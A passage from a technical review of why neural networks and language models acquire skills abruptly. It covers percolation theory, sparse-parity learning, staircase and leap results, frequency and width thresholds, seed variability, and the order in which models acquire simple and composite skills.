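The networks took longer to learn descriptions. At first they chose a suitable description about 10% of the time, which is chance with ten classes. After several thousand steps their accuracy began to rise steadily, reaching 30–35%. The researchers estimated that a network that had only memorised the pairs it had seen would have reached about 15%, and 20% at most, so the networks had evidently begun to work out which unseen pairs were valid. Percolation is meant to explain this part of the experiment, in which accuracy went from flat to rising but did not jump to a high level.

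### How well percolation predicted the shift

In the theory, a noun and a property are linked once the network has seen them together. If it has seen that men walk, that lawyers walk and that men can be stoic, a chain of links connects "lawyer" to "stoic", and the network can infer that the pair is valid. Once a large cluster of linked nouns and properties covers most of a class, the network can infer the validity of most pairs. With *E* nouns and *K* properties, the threshold is √(*EK*) links, so if the number of nouns is fixed, the improvement should begin after a number of training steps proportional to √*K*.

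Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800. The theory predicts that the improvement takes 1.6 times as many training steps to begin at the top of this range as at the bottom. When they divided the number of steps by √*K*, the curves for choosing valid descriptions bent at about the same place. They found the same with 1,800 nouns and with two classes. As expected, the number of properties did not affect when the networks learned grammar or the rules for verbs.

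The prediction failed for unscrambling descriptive sentences, where the turning point grew roughly as *K*^1.5, or as *K*² with 1,800 nouns. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this, but suspect that other mechanisms the network has to learn for the task are involved. They also did not measure the size of the cluster, which they found hard to define for a trained network, so their evidence is that the curves line up.

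The theory also predicts when the improvement begins less accurately than it predicts how that point shifts with *K*. In the main version, the threshold is √(900 × 18,000), or about 4,000 links. Each step contained 128 sentences, about a quarter of them descriptive, so a network would see 4,000 different pairs within about 130 steps, but the improvement began after thousands of steps. A network may need to see the same pair several times before it learns the link. Lubana and colleagues assume at least four times when they estimate what memorising could achieve. Requiring four sightings would put the threshold at roughly 7,000 steps, which is about right, but the threshold would then grow roughly as *K*^0.85, not *K*^0.5. If each sighting instead had a small, fixed chance of creating a link, the threshold would come later and still grow as *K*^0.5. The experiment does not establish which of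 these happens, and a 2.6-fold range of *K* is narrow for measuring an exponent.

### From artificial to natural text

The classes in the artificial language do not overlap, so any chain of links leads to a valid conclusion. In natural text, chains often lead to false conclusions. For example, people and engines both run, but only engines can be diesel. A model that accepted every chain would lose the distinctions between classes as soon as the large cluster formed. It would need a way to tell good chains from bad ones, such as requiring many shared properties, which could change or remove the threshold. The theory also allows chains of any length, while a real network has a limited number of layers to follow them.

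Links in natural text are not random either. A few words and ideas are very common, and most are rare. Lubana and colleagues note that when some items have far more links than others, the large cluster can grow more slowly past the threshold. For some distributions of links, its size grows with the square of the distance from the threshold instead of in proportion to it. The bend in the curve would then be much gentler, and researchers might not notice it in a test score.

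Theories built on skills assume that language divides into separate skills with fixed prerequisites, but nobody has a list of these skills or knows how many there are. Researchers therefore can't calculate in advance how large a model must be to cross a threshold. They can fit a theory to a jump afterwards, but a good fit is weak evidence because they can adjust the number of levels, the prerequisites and the required links. Zhao presents percolation as one of several models of sudden gains that are simple enough to analyse mathematically.

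A large language model can show a related threshold within a single prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid and gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 the sequence of words visited on a random walk. Once the walk was long enough, the model rapidly became better at predicting which words could come next. Shortly before that, its internal states for neighbouring words had become similar, which suggests that they had come to reflect the grid's layout. Copying pairs from earlier in the prompt could not account for the improvement. But the study varied prompt length, not model size or training, so it doesn't show that linked concepts cause sudden gains as models grow.

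## Why a composite task is hard to learn before its parts

Some of the theories above assume that learning one skill makes others learnable. The way networks train is a reason to expect this. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, using the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The gradient is a useful guide only if a small move towards the right rule lowers the loss a little. For some composite rules, such a move barely lowers the loss until the network has learned the parts.

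### No credit for a nearly right guess

The standard example is sparse parity, the odd-or-even task from the first section. Suppose the hidden positions are 5, 12 and 40, and a learner has found 5 and 12. The parity of those two bits is the right answer when bit 40 is 0 and the wrong one when it is 1. Each happens half the time, so the learner does no better than chance, and the same is true of a learner that has found 15 out of 16 positions.

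Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) express this in terms of correlations in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity is the product of the hidden bits, and the products over two different sets of positions have a correlation of exactly zero. Testing a guess at the hidden positions against the data therefore shows only whether the whole guess is right.

There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, and about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16. At a million guesses a second, a learner could try every set of 4 in under a second, but would need about 15 years to try every set of 16. If it could look for the 16 positions in four separate groups of four, it would need at most about 2.5 million guesses.

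The difficulty is that the learner lacks a way to search the 4.9 × 10¹⁴ possible sets, not that it lacks information. Identifying one set takes about 49 bits, and each answer provides at most one bit, so about 50 examples are enough in principle.

### How networks find short parities

A unit in a network responds to a weighted sum of all the bits. Because its response is nonlinear, its output correlates weakly with many parities at once, including the right one, so the network does not have to test them one at a time. This gives the gradient a small component towards the hidden positions. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) puts the initial size of the gradient at roughly *d*^(−(*k*−1)/2) for the hidden positions and *d*^(−(*k*+1)/2) for the others, where *d* is the number of positions and *k* the number of hidden ones.

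For 4 hidden positions out of 64, that is 1/512 against 1/32,768. Detecting a signal of 1/512 amid the random variation between examples takes about 512², or 262,000, examples. In general it takes about *d*^(*k*−1) examples, so when *d* is 64, each additional hidden position multiplies the number by 64. These figures leave out constant factors and assume that *k* is small compared with *d*, but they explain why 4 positions are feasible and 16 are not. For the general problem of learning parities, *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that the gradient is essentially the same whichever parity is correct, and that a wider or deeper network does not help.

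Barak and colleagues trained many types of network to compute the parity of 2 to 4 hidden positions out of 10 to 30. Every type learned the task within 100,000 steps in at least some runs. In most types, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose quickly. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did, so the networks were not searching at random. Measurements inside the networks showed steady progress while accuracy was flat. The researchers also proved that one idealised network has an error rate of at least 49% for almost all of the training time before it succeeds.

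A sudden gain can occur without a missing prerequisite. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained networks on five parity tasks that did not build on one another. Each task depended on 3 hidden positions out of 32. The networks learned each one abruptly, starting with the most frequent. A formula whose single constant was fitted to the first task predicted when the networks would learn the other four.

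### Sixteen positions in four groups

In the experiment mentioned in the first section, Michaud and colleagues tested networks on a parity that was too long to find directly but had parts short enough to find. Each input had 64 random bits and four control bits, one for each hidden group of four positions. When one control bit was on, the answer was the parity of its group, and when all four were on, it was the parity of all 16 positions. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units.

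When the training mix included the parts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task, most of them within 2 × 10⁸ examples, a tenth of the limit. None of the 40 networks trained without the parts learned it. Each training step contained 2,000 examples of every task in the mix, so if the limit counts examples of all tasks, the networks trained without the parts saw up to five times as many composite examples as those trained with them.

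Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer learns the parity of each group from that group's own task, so the second layer has to combine only four values and the network never has to search for 16 positions at once. A network that has learned the parity of only three of the four groups still gets half the composite answers wrong, and its score can rise only once it learns the fourth. This is very close to the missing-concept hypothesis, with the fourth group's parity as the missing concept instead of primality.

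The effect of depth partly supports this explanation. Of 40 networks with a single hidden layer of 128 units, 19 learned the composite. Widening that layer to 361 units, to about match the parameter count of the two-layer networks, did not help; 16 of 40 succeeded. The two-layer networks also learned much faster. But the single-layer networks still did far better than those trained on the composite alone, even though they have no second layer in which to combine the group parities. Michaud and colleagues conclude that training on the parts must also help in some other way. Such training may help the network identify which 16 of the 64 positions matter.

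Thirteen of the 40 networks still failed even though the parts were in their training data. The task was also unusually favourable to the hypothesis, because the control bits identify which parts belong to the composite and a network gets no credit on parity until it has learned the last part. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad corpus of text.

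### Staircases

Partial knowledge improves the score on most composite tasks. A series of papers by Abbe and co-workers examines how much partial credit a network needs to learn the whole task. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on two targets, both computed from strings of 30 bits written as +1 or −1. One target was the product of ten of the bits (a ten-position parity). The other was the sum *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ and so on, up to the same ten-bit product. The network learned the sum almost perfectly but made no progress on the product alone.

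The first term depends on a single bit, so the network finds it easily. Once it has *x*₁, it only has to find one more position to learn *x*₁*x*₂, and so on up the staircase. The researchers measured how strongly the network's output contained each term and found that it had learned the terms from shortest to longest.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) proved in *The merged-staircase property* that a two-layer network can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to *d* only if the target's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. Apart from some special cases, this condition is also sufficient. The sum *z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + *z*₄ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄ meets it without any products of two or three variables, so the steps need not be nested products. For this target, the network only has to know which positions matter, not how to combine some of them.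 This may be how the parts helped the single-layer networks of Michaud and colleagues.

The 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues extends this to larger steps. It defines the leap of a target as the largest number of new variables that the network has to find at once, if the terms come in the best possible order. Training then takes about *d*^(leap − 1) steps, or about *d* steps if the leap is 1. For *d* = 100, and again without constant factors, this gives:

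| Target | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Product of eight variables | 8 | 10¹⁴ |
| The same product plus the product of the first four | 4 | 10⁶ |
| Full staircase up to eight variables | 1 | 100 |

Adding one intermediate term cuts the training time by a factor of 100 million. In a simulation with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5, the error fell in abrupt drops separated by plateaus. Abbe and colleagues show that larger leaps mean longer plateaus. They proved this rule for one class of targets under technical assumptions, and conjecture that it holds much more widely. If we apply it loosely to the experiment by Michaud and colleagues, adding the four parts reduces the leap from 16 to 4.

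Adding up the primes in a list differs from parity because partial knowledge of primality improves the score. Suppose each list has five numbers drawn at random from 2 to 100, and the model adds perfectly. If it adds everything, it gets 0.1% of the lists right, because all five numbers are rarely prime. If it leaves out the even numbers above 2, it gets 23% right. Leaving out the larger multiples of 3 as well raises the score to 62%, those of 5 to 86%, and those of 7 to 100%. Each rule raises the score before the model has the next, so a model could in principle learn primality from the sums alone. The results on parity therefore show how strong the effect of a missing part can be, but they don't establish its strength for primes.

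### Teaching the intermediate concept

An older experiment, described in *Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2013), used pictures instead of bits to test the idea that people learn some abstract concepts only because others teach them the intermediate ones. Each image contained three shapes, each made of five squares and randomly rotated and scaled, and the task was to decide whether all three were the same shape. The researchers split a network into two parts. The first learned from labels to identify the shape, if any, in each block of the image, and the second learned to answer the question from the first part's outputs. This network learned the task perfectly from a few tens of thousands of examples, while all the other methods they tried did no better than chance.

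The journal version, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), gives a less absolute result. These are the error rates on new images, where guessing gives 50%:

| Training images | With shape labels | Same structure, no shape labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

A larger network without shape labels reduced the error to 6.7%. Most other methods stayed near 50% even with 80,000 images. In a control experiment, Gülçehre and Bengio gave ordinary networks the identity, rotation and size of each shape directly. These networks made no errors, so the second half of the task was easy on its own. The researchers attribute the difficulty to learning both halves together.

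Later work removed the need for the labels. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, reached 1% error with the same number of training images and no shape labels. Their network was small and generic, and it succeeded because of improved training methods that had become standard by then. They also found that a copy of the original network made progress if they trained it for more than 1,000 passes through the data. On a related task with two shapes, *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports that networks could learn to compare shapes that were not in the training data. They needed fewer training shapes when the training set-up made them more likely to form new internal features.

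A network could learn the intermediate concept from the final answers alone. Labels for that concept had been necessary for success in 2013, but only for the networks and training methods of the time.

### Difficulty and demand

How long a network takes to learn a skill also depends on how often the training data call for it. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine the two influences in one rule. They describe training as a series of sudden acquisitions, each adding a reusable computation. The time to learn a computation is

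*T* ∝ κ / *p*,

where *p* is its demand, the share of training examples that require it, and κ is its conditional complexity, or how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. Examples that require the computation push the parameters in the same useful direction, while the rest are assumed to have almost no effect on it, so progress per step is proportional to *p*. The complexity κ is the distance the parameters still have to go, divided by the average progress from a relevant example.

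In their illustration, a network has to learn *x*⁸. This may be very hard to learn directly, even if every example requires it. But a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times, to get *x*², *x*⁴ and *x*⁸.

Suppose that 10% of examples ask for squares and 50% ask for *x*⁸, and that the *x*⁸ examples don't help the network learn squaring. Let squaring have a complexity of 1, and let *x*⁸ have a complexity of 100 before the network can square and 5 afterward. Under the rule, squaring takes 1/0.1 = 10 units of time and *x*⁸ then takes another 5/0.5 = 10, for a total of 20. Learning *x*⁸ directly would take 100/0.5 = 200. If only 0.2% of examples asked for squares, squaring would take 1/0.002 = 500 units, so the network would learn *x*⁸ first.

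In the theory, a skill is on a network's frontier if the network has learned all its prerequisites but not the skill itself. The network next learns the frontier skill with the highest *p*/κ, and learning that skill may add others to the frontier.

Minniti and colleagues tested the rule on parities. In one experiment, a network learned 64 separate two-position parities, with the most common one 64 times as frequent as the rarest. As in the language models that Kangaslahti and colleagues studied, abrupt drops in loss combined into a smooth average. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical drop on a single task. The network generally learned more frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In four further runs, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77.

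In another experiment, the researchers combined parities into composite tasks. Each composite used NAND, an operation that gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, to combine the answer to a simpler "parent" task with a new two-position parity. The researchers then varied how often the composites appeared compared with their parents.

| Frequency of composite relative to parent | Composites learned before their parents |
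|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

A model can therefore learn the same tasks in either order, depending on the data. In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, learning time was almost exactly inversely proportional to a task's frequency, and each further level added only about 14% to it. Minniti and colleagues describe this as a soft penalty for depth, "not a strict prerequisite relation".

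The choice of NAND matters because one input is enough to determine the output half the time. If that input is 0, the output must be 1, whereas one input of a two-input parity gives no information about the output. In the terms of Abbe and colleagues, a NAND of two parities is a constant plus a multiple of each parity and of their product, so it contains the parent's parity as a separate term. The leap is therefore no larger than for the parent alone, and a network can discover the parent's positions from composite examples. If the composite were a 16-position parity instead, a fivefold change in frequency would hardly matter.

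A network that can answer a composite task before its parent task may still compute the parent's parity as a step in the composite. Minniti and colleagues recorded when the network could answer each task, which does not rule this out. When composites were five times as frequent, a model in which the network learns each task directly fit the loss better than one in which it builds on the parents, with a median error of 0.070 bits against 0.136. This is indirect evidence that the network learned the composites without using the parents.

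The researchers also supplied intermediate steps directly, much as Gülçehre and Bengio had. They trained transformers to write numbers in English words from only 300 examples. An ordinary transformer learned much of the task without the intermediate steps, getting 84.9% of its test numbers exactly right. When the training also rewarded it for matching the intermediate results of a model built from a number-naming program, it got 94.7%. For numbers with zeros between other digits, such as 3002, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 89.0%. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tested their theory on natural language.

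### When a part is necessary

A network could compute a 16-position parity without the four group parities, by counting the ones at all 16 positions and checking whether the total is even. In the experiment by Michaud and colleagues, the parts are prerequisites only for learning the composite, and whether they are needed even for that depends on the learner.

Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the hidden positions from a little over 64 examples if all the answers are correct, without learning simpler tasks first. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that even gradient training can learn parities in a reasonable time, given small enough batches and a specially designed starting point that contains no information about the hidden positions. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025)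 points out that a proof that a specific target is hard to learn can apply only to a particular algorithm and type of model.

Whether a part is necessary for learning also depends on the training budget. If learning the composite task directly takes longer than the budget allows, the network has to learn the part first. With a larger budget, learning the part first only saves time. The 40 failures without the parts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 7% within 2 × 10⁹ examples, and they leave open what would happen with a thousand times as many. The theoretical weakness of the signal from a 16-position parity is a better reason than the number of failures to expect continued failure.

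Primality is the reverse case. A model must distinguish primes from other numbers in some form to add up the primes in arbitrary new lists. But it could learn this distinction along with the task, because each divisibility rule it learns already improves its sums, so separate examples about primes might only speed up the learning. Those examples would matter most if the training text contained few sums of primes and many statements about which numbers are prime. The model would then probably learn the distinction from the statements long before it had seen enough sums to learn it from the sums alone.

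## Why larger models acquire concepts that smaller ones miss

When a model learns a concept depends partly on how often it needs that concept to predict the training data. This frequency may also determine how large a model has to be to learn the concept at all.

### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assumed that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, each either learned or not. Retrieving a particular fact could be one skill and continuing a numbered list another. Models learn the most used skills first, and the *k*-th skill, ranked by use, helps with a share of predictions proportional to *k*^−(α+1).

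If every skill needs the same number of parameters, a model ten times as large can learn ten times as many skills. Adding up the frequencies of the skills that a model of size *N* lacks gives an avoidable loss proportional to *N*^−α. The loss therefore falls smoothly with size, even though each skill is acquired all at once. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 for the Pythia models, which means that doubling a model's size removes less than 6% of the avoidable loss, and that learning a skill half as frequent takes a model about 1.9 times as large. If primality was rarely needed to predict the training text, it would be among the less frequent skills, and only a large model would learn it.

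The theory worked well on a set of 500 parity tasks, the most common of which appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Each task had a rough network size below which networks failed to learn it, while the average loss across tasks fell smoothly as networks grew. The evidence from real text was weaker. The loss on some words dropped sharply at one model size, but on most words it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on many skills, but they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They trained with only one random seed per size, so some of the sharp drops could also be noise.

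*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to models limited by both size and the amount of distinct text available. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates the effect of longer training. The theory ranks skills by frequency alone, whereas Minniti and colleagues add conditional complexity. It also assumes that a small network uses its parameters for the common skills, without explaining why.

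### Why the fifth neuron matters

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, derive the order of learning from a network simple enough to analyse. The network compresses its input into *N* numbers, one per neuron, and uses them to answer questions from several tasks. *N* is the network's width. Each task depends on certain features of the input, and a feature's strength is the amount of error on that task that disappears if the network keeps the feature. The best network of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility, where

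utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and has five features, with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. A rare task makes up the other 5% and has one feature, with strength 1.

| Width | Feature added at this width | Utility | Average error left | Error left on the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common, strength 1 | 0.950 | 0.490 | 100% |
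| 2 | Common, strength 1/4 | 0.238 | 0.253 | 100% |
| 3 | Common, strength 1/9 | 0.106 | 0.147 | 100% |
| 4 | Common, strength 1/16 | 0.059 | 0.088 | 100% |
| 5 | Rare, strength 1 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0% |
| 6 | Common, strength 1/25 | 0.038 | 0 | 0% |

The rare feature ranks fifth, so a network of width 4 misses it and a network of width 5 keeps it. Performance on the rare task goes from complete failure to a perfect score at that point, while the average error shows no unusual change.

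The network of width 4 could represent the rare feature. If it trained on the rare task alone, a single neuron would be enough. It doesn't learn the feature because it would have to give up the common task's fourth feature, which has slightly higher utility. If the rare task made up 6% of the examples instead of 5%, its feature would have a utility of 0.060, compared with 0.94/16, or 0.059, for the common task's fourth feature, and the network of width 4 would learn it. At width 3 the rare task would need more than 10% of the examples, and at width 2 more than 20%.

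A task's complexity matters as well as its frequency. If the rare task depended on ten features of strength 1/10 instead of one of strength 1, each feature would have a utility of only 0.005, and the network would need many more neurons to learn the task.

Huang and colleagues trained networks of various widths on 32 tasks, and the errors matched the theory. Extending training from 100,000 steps to a million did not help the narrower networks with the tasks they had missed. Published scaling laws also suggest that more data cannot fully make up for a small size. These laws extend the formula for the loss from the first section with a term for the amount of data, *D*:

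*L* = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is again the number of parameters and the other symbols are constants. Unlimited data removes only the last term. With α at 0.46, the value Huang and colleagues cite, a model a tenth the size of another keeps a middle term 2.9 times as large however much text it trains on. As they note, such power laws need not hold for unlimited data, so this argument is only suggestive.

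In this theory, no two tasks share a feature, so the theory leaves out prerequisites that several tasks share. But the same mathematics can include them, because a shared feature's utilities add up across tasks. Suppose the rare 5% consists of five tasks, each making up 1% of the examples and all depending on the same feature of strength 1. The feature still has a utility of 0.05, so a network of width 5 learns all five tasks together. If each task needed its own feature, each feature would have a utility of 0.01 and the network would learn none of the five tasks. Primality could work like the shared feature if sums of primes, counts of primes and similar questions were each rare but all depended on it.

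### How common tasks erase rare ones

Training changes a network gradually, and a small network may briefly learn a rare feature and then lose it. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with one neuron trained on a common task and a rare task, which push its weights in different directions. When the neuron mostly serves the common task, each rare example multiplies its slight alignment with the rare feature by 1 + 2η, where η is the step size, and each common example multiplies it by 1 − 2η. If η is 0.01 and 19 common examples follow each rare one, the alignment grows by 2% and then shrinks by 32%, so it is smaller by the time the next rare example arrives.

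A wider network escapes this cycle because a common task pulls on the neurons only through the part the network has not yet learned, so the pull is weak once the network has learned most of the task. In the example above, the rare feature is worth 0.050. At width 4, a neuron that drifts towards it loses a common feature worth 0.059, and training pulls the neuron back. At width 5, what remains of the common task for the fifth neuron to learn is worth only 0.038, less than the rare feature.

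To test whether forgetting matters, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied the missing examples in one batch to keep the total number the same. Narrow networks picked up the rare feature after each batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept part of what they had learned each time and built on it. Long gaps between examples, and not just their low frequency, can therefore prevent a small network from learning a task.

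### A hidden order among words

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks. They chose 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens were followed by a third that indicated whether the first had the lower value. For example, in "address analyze pony", the word "pony" meant that "address" had a lower value than "analyze". In the addition task, the third token was the one whose value equalled the sum of the first two, with the count starting again from 0 after 99. Training included only half of the 10,000 possible pairs, so to do well on the rest the models had to learn the hidden order or the rule for addition.

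The researchers varied how often the tasks appeared, from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models generally learned rarer tasks. With about 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of all sizes improved along roughly the same curve when compared at the same loss on ordinary text. With one example per batch, or one in about four million tokens, the smaller models departed from that curve one after another, and their loss on the comparison task stopped falling. That frequency still amounts to about 50,000 examples over the full run, or ten for each pair in the training half. On the addition task, only larger models trained with frequent examples went from memorising pairs to solving new ones.

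The larger models also represented the relevant concepts more clearly. In a model that had learned the comparison task, Huang and colleagues found a single direction in the activations that encoded a token's place in the hidden order. When they replaced a token's value along this direction with another token's, the model's answer fitted the new value 96% of the time, so it was using the order to answer. The order was clearer in larger models and in those that had seen more examples. For addition, they looked for wave-like patterns suited to modular arithmetic, with similar results. Models with clearer versions of these features also did better on new pairs.

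This result is close to the missing-concept hypothesis, because some models acquired the hidden order while smaller ones trained on the same data did not. But for the comparison task, the researchers searched only the 50 directions in which the activations varied most, so a small model could have had a faint version of the order in other directions. The tasks were also not composite, and the experiment does not show what happens when several tasks depend on the same concept.

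To check whether ordinary text interfered with the comparison task, Huang and colleagues inserted 100 examples of the task every 100 batches. For the neurons most involved in the task, they compared the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the task, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The average was almost exactly 0 for the 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02, and 0.10 for the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09. Ordinary text therefore moved these neurons much more erratically in the small model. But the small model's average is positive, which at face value means the text pushed slightly towards the task. This suggests that noise drowned out the rare examples more than common tasks steadily erased them.

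### Facts that are worth the space

More than one research group has found evidence for a frequency threshold. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments on invented biographies mentioned earlier. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts in them, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

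Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a bag of limited size. Each additional unit of capacity goes where it reduces the loss most. At first it goes to ordinary web text, but the gains there shrink as the model grows, and eventually learning a biography reduces the loss more. Because all the biographies appear equally often, they become worth learning at about the same model size, and the score jumps. In a subject that mixes common and rare facts, the thresholds would differ and the jump could disappear.

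The theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.28. The measured exponent was about 1.15, which means a model must be about 1.8 times as large to learn a fact that is half as frequent. This is close to the factor of 1.9 from the quantization theory.

Most of these experiments concern separate facts, which a model can memorise without learning a concept. But Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds in model size and frequency when they trained models to calculate the slope between two points. The models saw new random coordinates each time, so the task was closer to learning a rule.

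### The luck of the seed

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments from the first section in which runs split into successes and failures. In the addition task, networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits had to add 40-digit numbers. None of the smallest networks succeeded. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead of depth, but most runs at those sizes still failed. As the networks grew further, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

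The researchers take the smallest model size at which any run succeeds as the minimum capacity for the task. A study with one run per size could easily overestimate this minimum. Suppose 20% of small models and 90% of large ones learn the concept of primality. If a laboratory trains one of each, there is a 72% chance that only the large one learns it, which would look like a strict size threshold. With ten small models, there is an 89% chance that at least one learns it.

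The addition runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the loss on each answer's worst token. Larger models aren't always more likely to succeed. On the counting task, widening the networks lowered the share of successful runs over part of the range of widths, even though the successful runs kept getting better.

In one experiment, researchers randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, then continued training them on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. They trained the smaller model with 80 random seeds per mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing, and the split also appeared in the loss. Above 20%, all 80 reached about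 the level of guessing or better. The larger model already did so at 10%. But the groups differed in whether the models gave valid answers to multiple-choice questions at all, so the experiment is mainly about learning a format rather than a concept.

Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, as English does, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the English rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the other gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?". Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, so they applied neither consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger networks had learned a definite rule,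 but which one depended on the random seed. A large model might likewise learn with some seeds that primes have no smaller divisors except 1, and with others that primes are odd.

The random seed matters much less for average scores on broad tests. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found similar accuracy across seeds in all but two of the 50 runs. On individual questions, different seeds agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so similar averages can hide differences in what each model learned. For example, Baherwani and colleagues found that some of the smaller Pythia models never succeeded at a single repetition task, while all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

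### What a model can represent and what it learns

Some networks are too small to learn certain concepts. Zhao and colleagues trained one-layer networks to count. The networks counted almost perfectly on sequences of the lengths used in training, but none could count on sequences twice as long, whatever their width or random seed. More examples of the same kind would probably not have helped.

In other cases a small model can represent a concept but doesn't learn it from its data. The smaller Qwen models had the capacity to answer in the right format, since all of them did so when exam questions were more frequent. The smaller OLMo models could probably represent the hidden order too, since they kept up with the larger ones when examples were common. The addition task is less clear, because the smaller models failed even with frequent examples.

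If a small model has not learned the concept of primality because examples are too rare, it could learn it from more frequent examples without being made larger. If the random seed is the cause, another run might learn the concept from the same data. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be more efficient than training a larger model. However, this can make the model lose another feature, as in the example of the two tasks, where a network of width 4 can learn the rare feature only by dropping a common one.

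Gu and colleagues found this trade-off in a model with 410 million parameters. Raising the share of biographies to 30% of the training data made the model unacceptably worse at other tasks, and it still recalled almost none of them. When the researchers instead kept a random quarter of the biographies and repeated each one more often, the model could answer 24% of questions about the full set, and its general ability stayed within acceptable limits. With 56% of the biographies it answered 40%, but with 62.5% each one was again too rare and the score fell back to near zero.

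Training a small model on fewer facts, so that it sees each one more often, means it won't learn the facts left out. But if the model learns a general rule from fewer examples, it can apply the rule to the rest. A small model might therefore learn primality better from a limited range of numbers that it sees often than from a wide range that it sees rarely, provided the limited range is large enough that memorising its primes isn't easier than learning the rule.

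## The order in which language models acquire simple and composite skills

If a model needs a concept to perform a task, it should learn the concept no later than the task. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for this order in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* by testing checkpoints from several families of language models on simple tasks and on composites of those tasks. Their "implicit curriculum hypothesis" holds that models acquire skills in a stable order, with components before composites, even though nobody arranges the training data as a curriculum.

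### Tasks with known parts

The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural, naming a country's capital, translating a word and doing short sums. They then chained some of these into 38 composite tasks, so they knew the components of each composite by construction. Two examples:

| Composite task | Example | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Put a verb in its *-ing* form, in capitals | run → RUNNING | run → running; b → B |
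| Translate from Spanish to English and reverse the result | hola → olleh | hola → hello; cat → tac |

A model saw a few solved examples in its prompt and had to give exactly the right output for a new input. Liu and colleagues caution that the components reflect how they built the tasks. A model might solve a composite in some other way.

The researchers tested models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families, using about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training. They reported a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. They considered a task acquired at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold, which was 80% in the main results. Tasks that a model never acquired were tied for last in its acquisition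 order.

### How similar the order is across models

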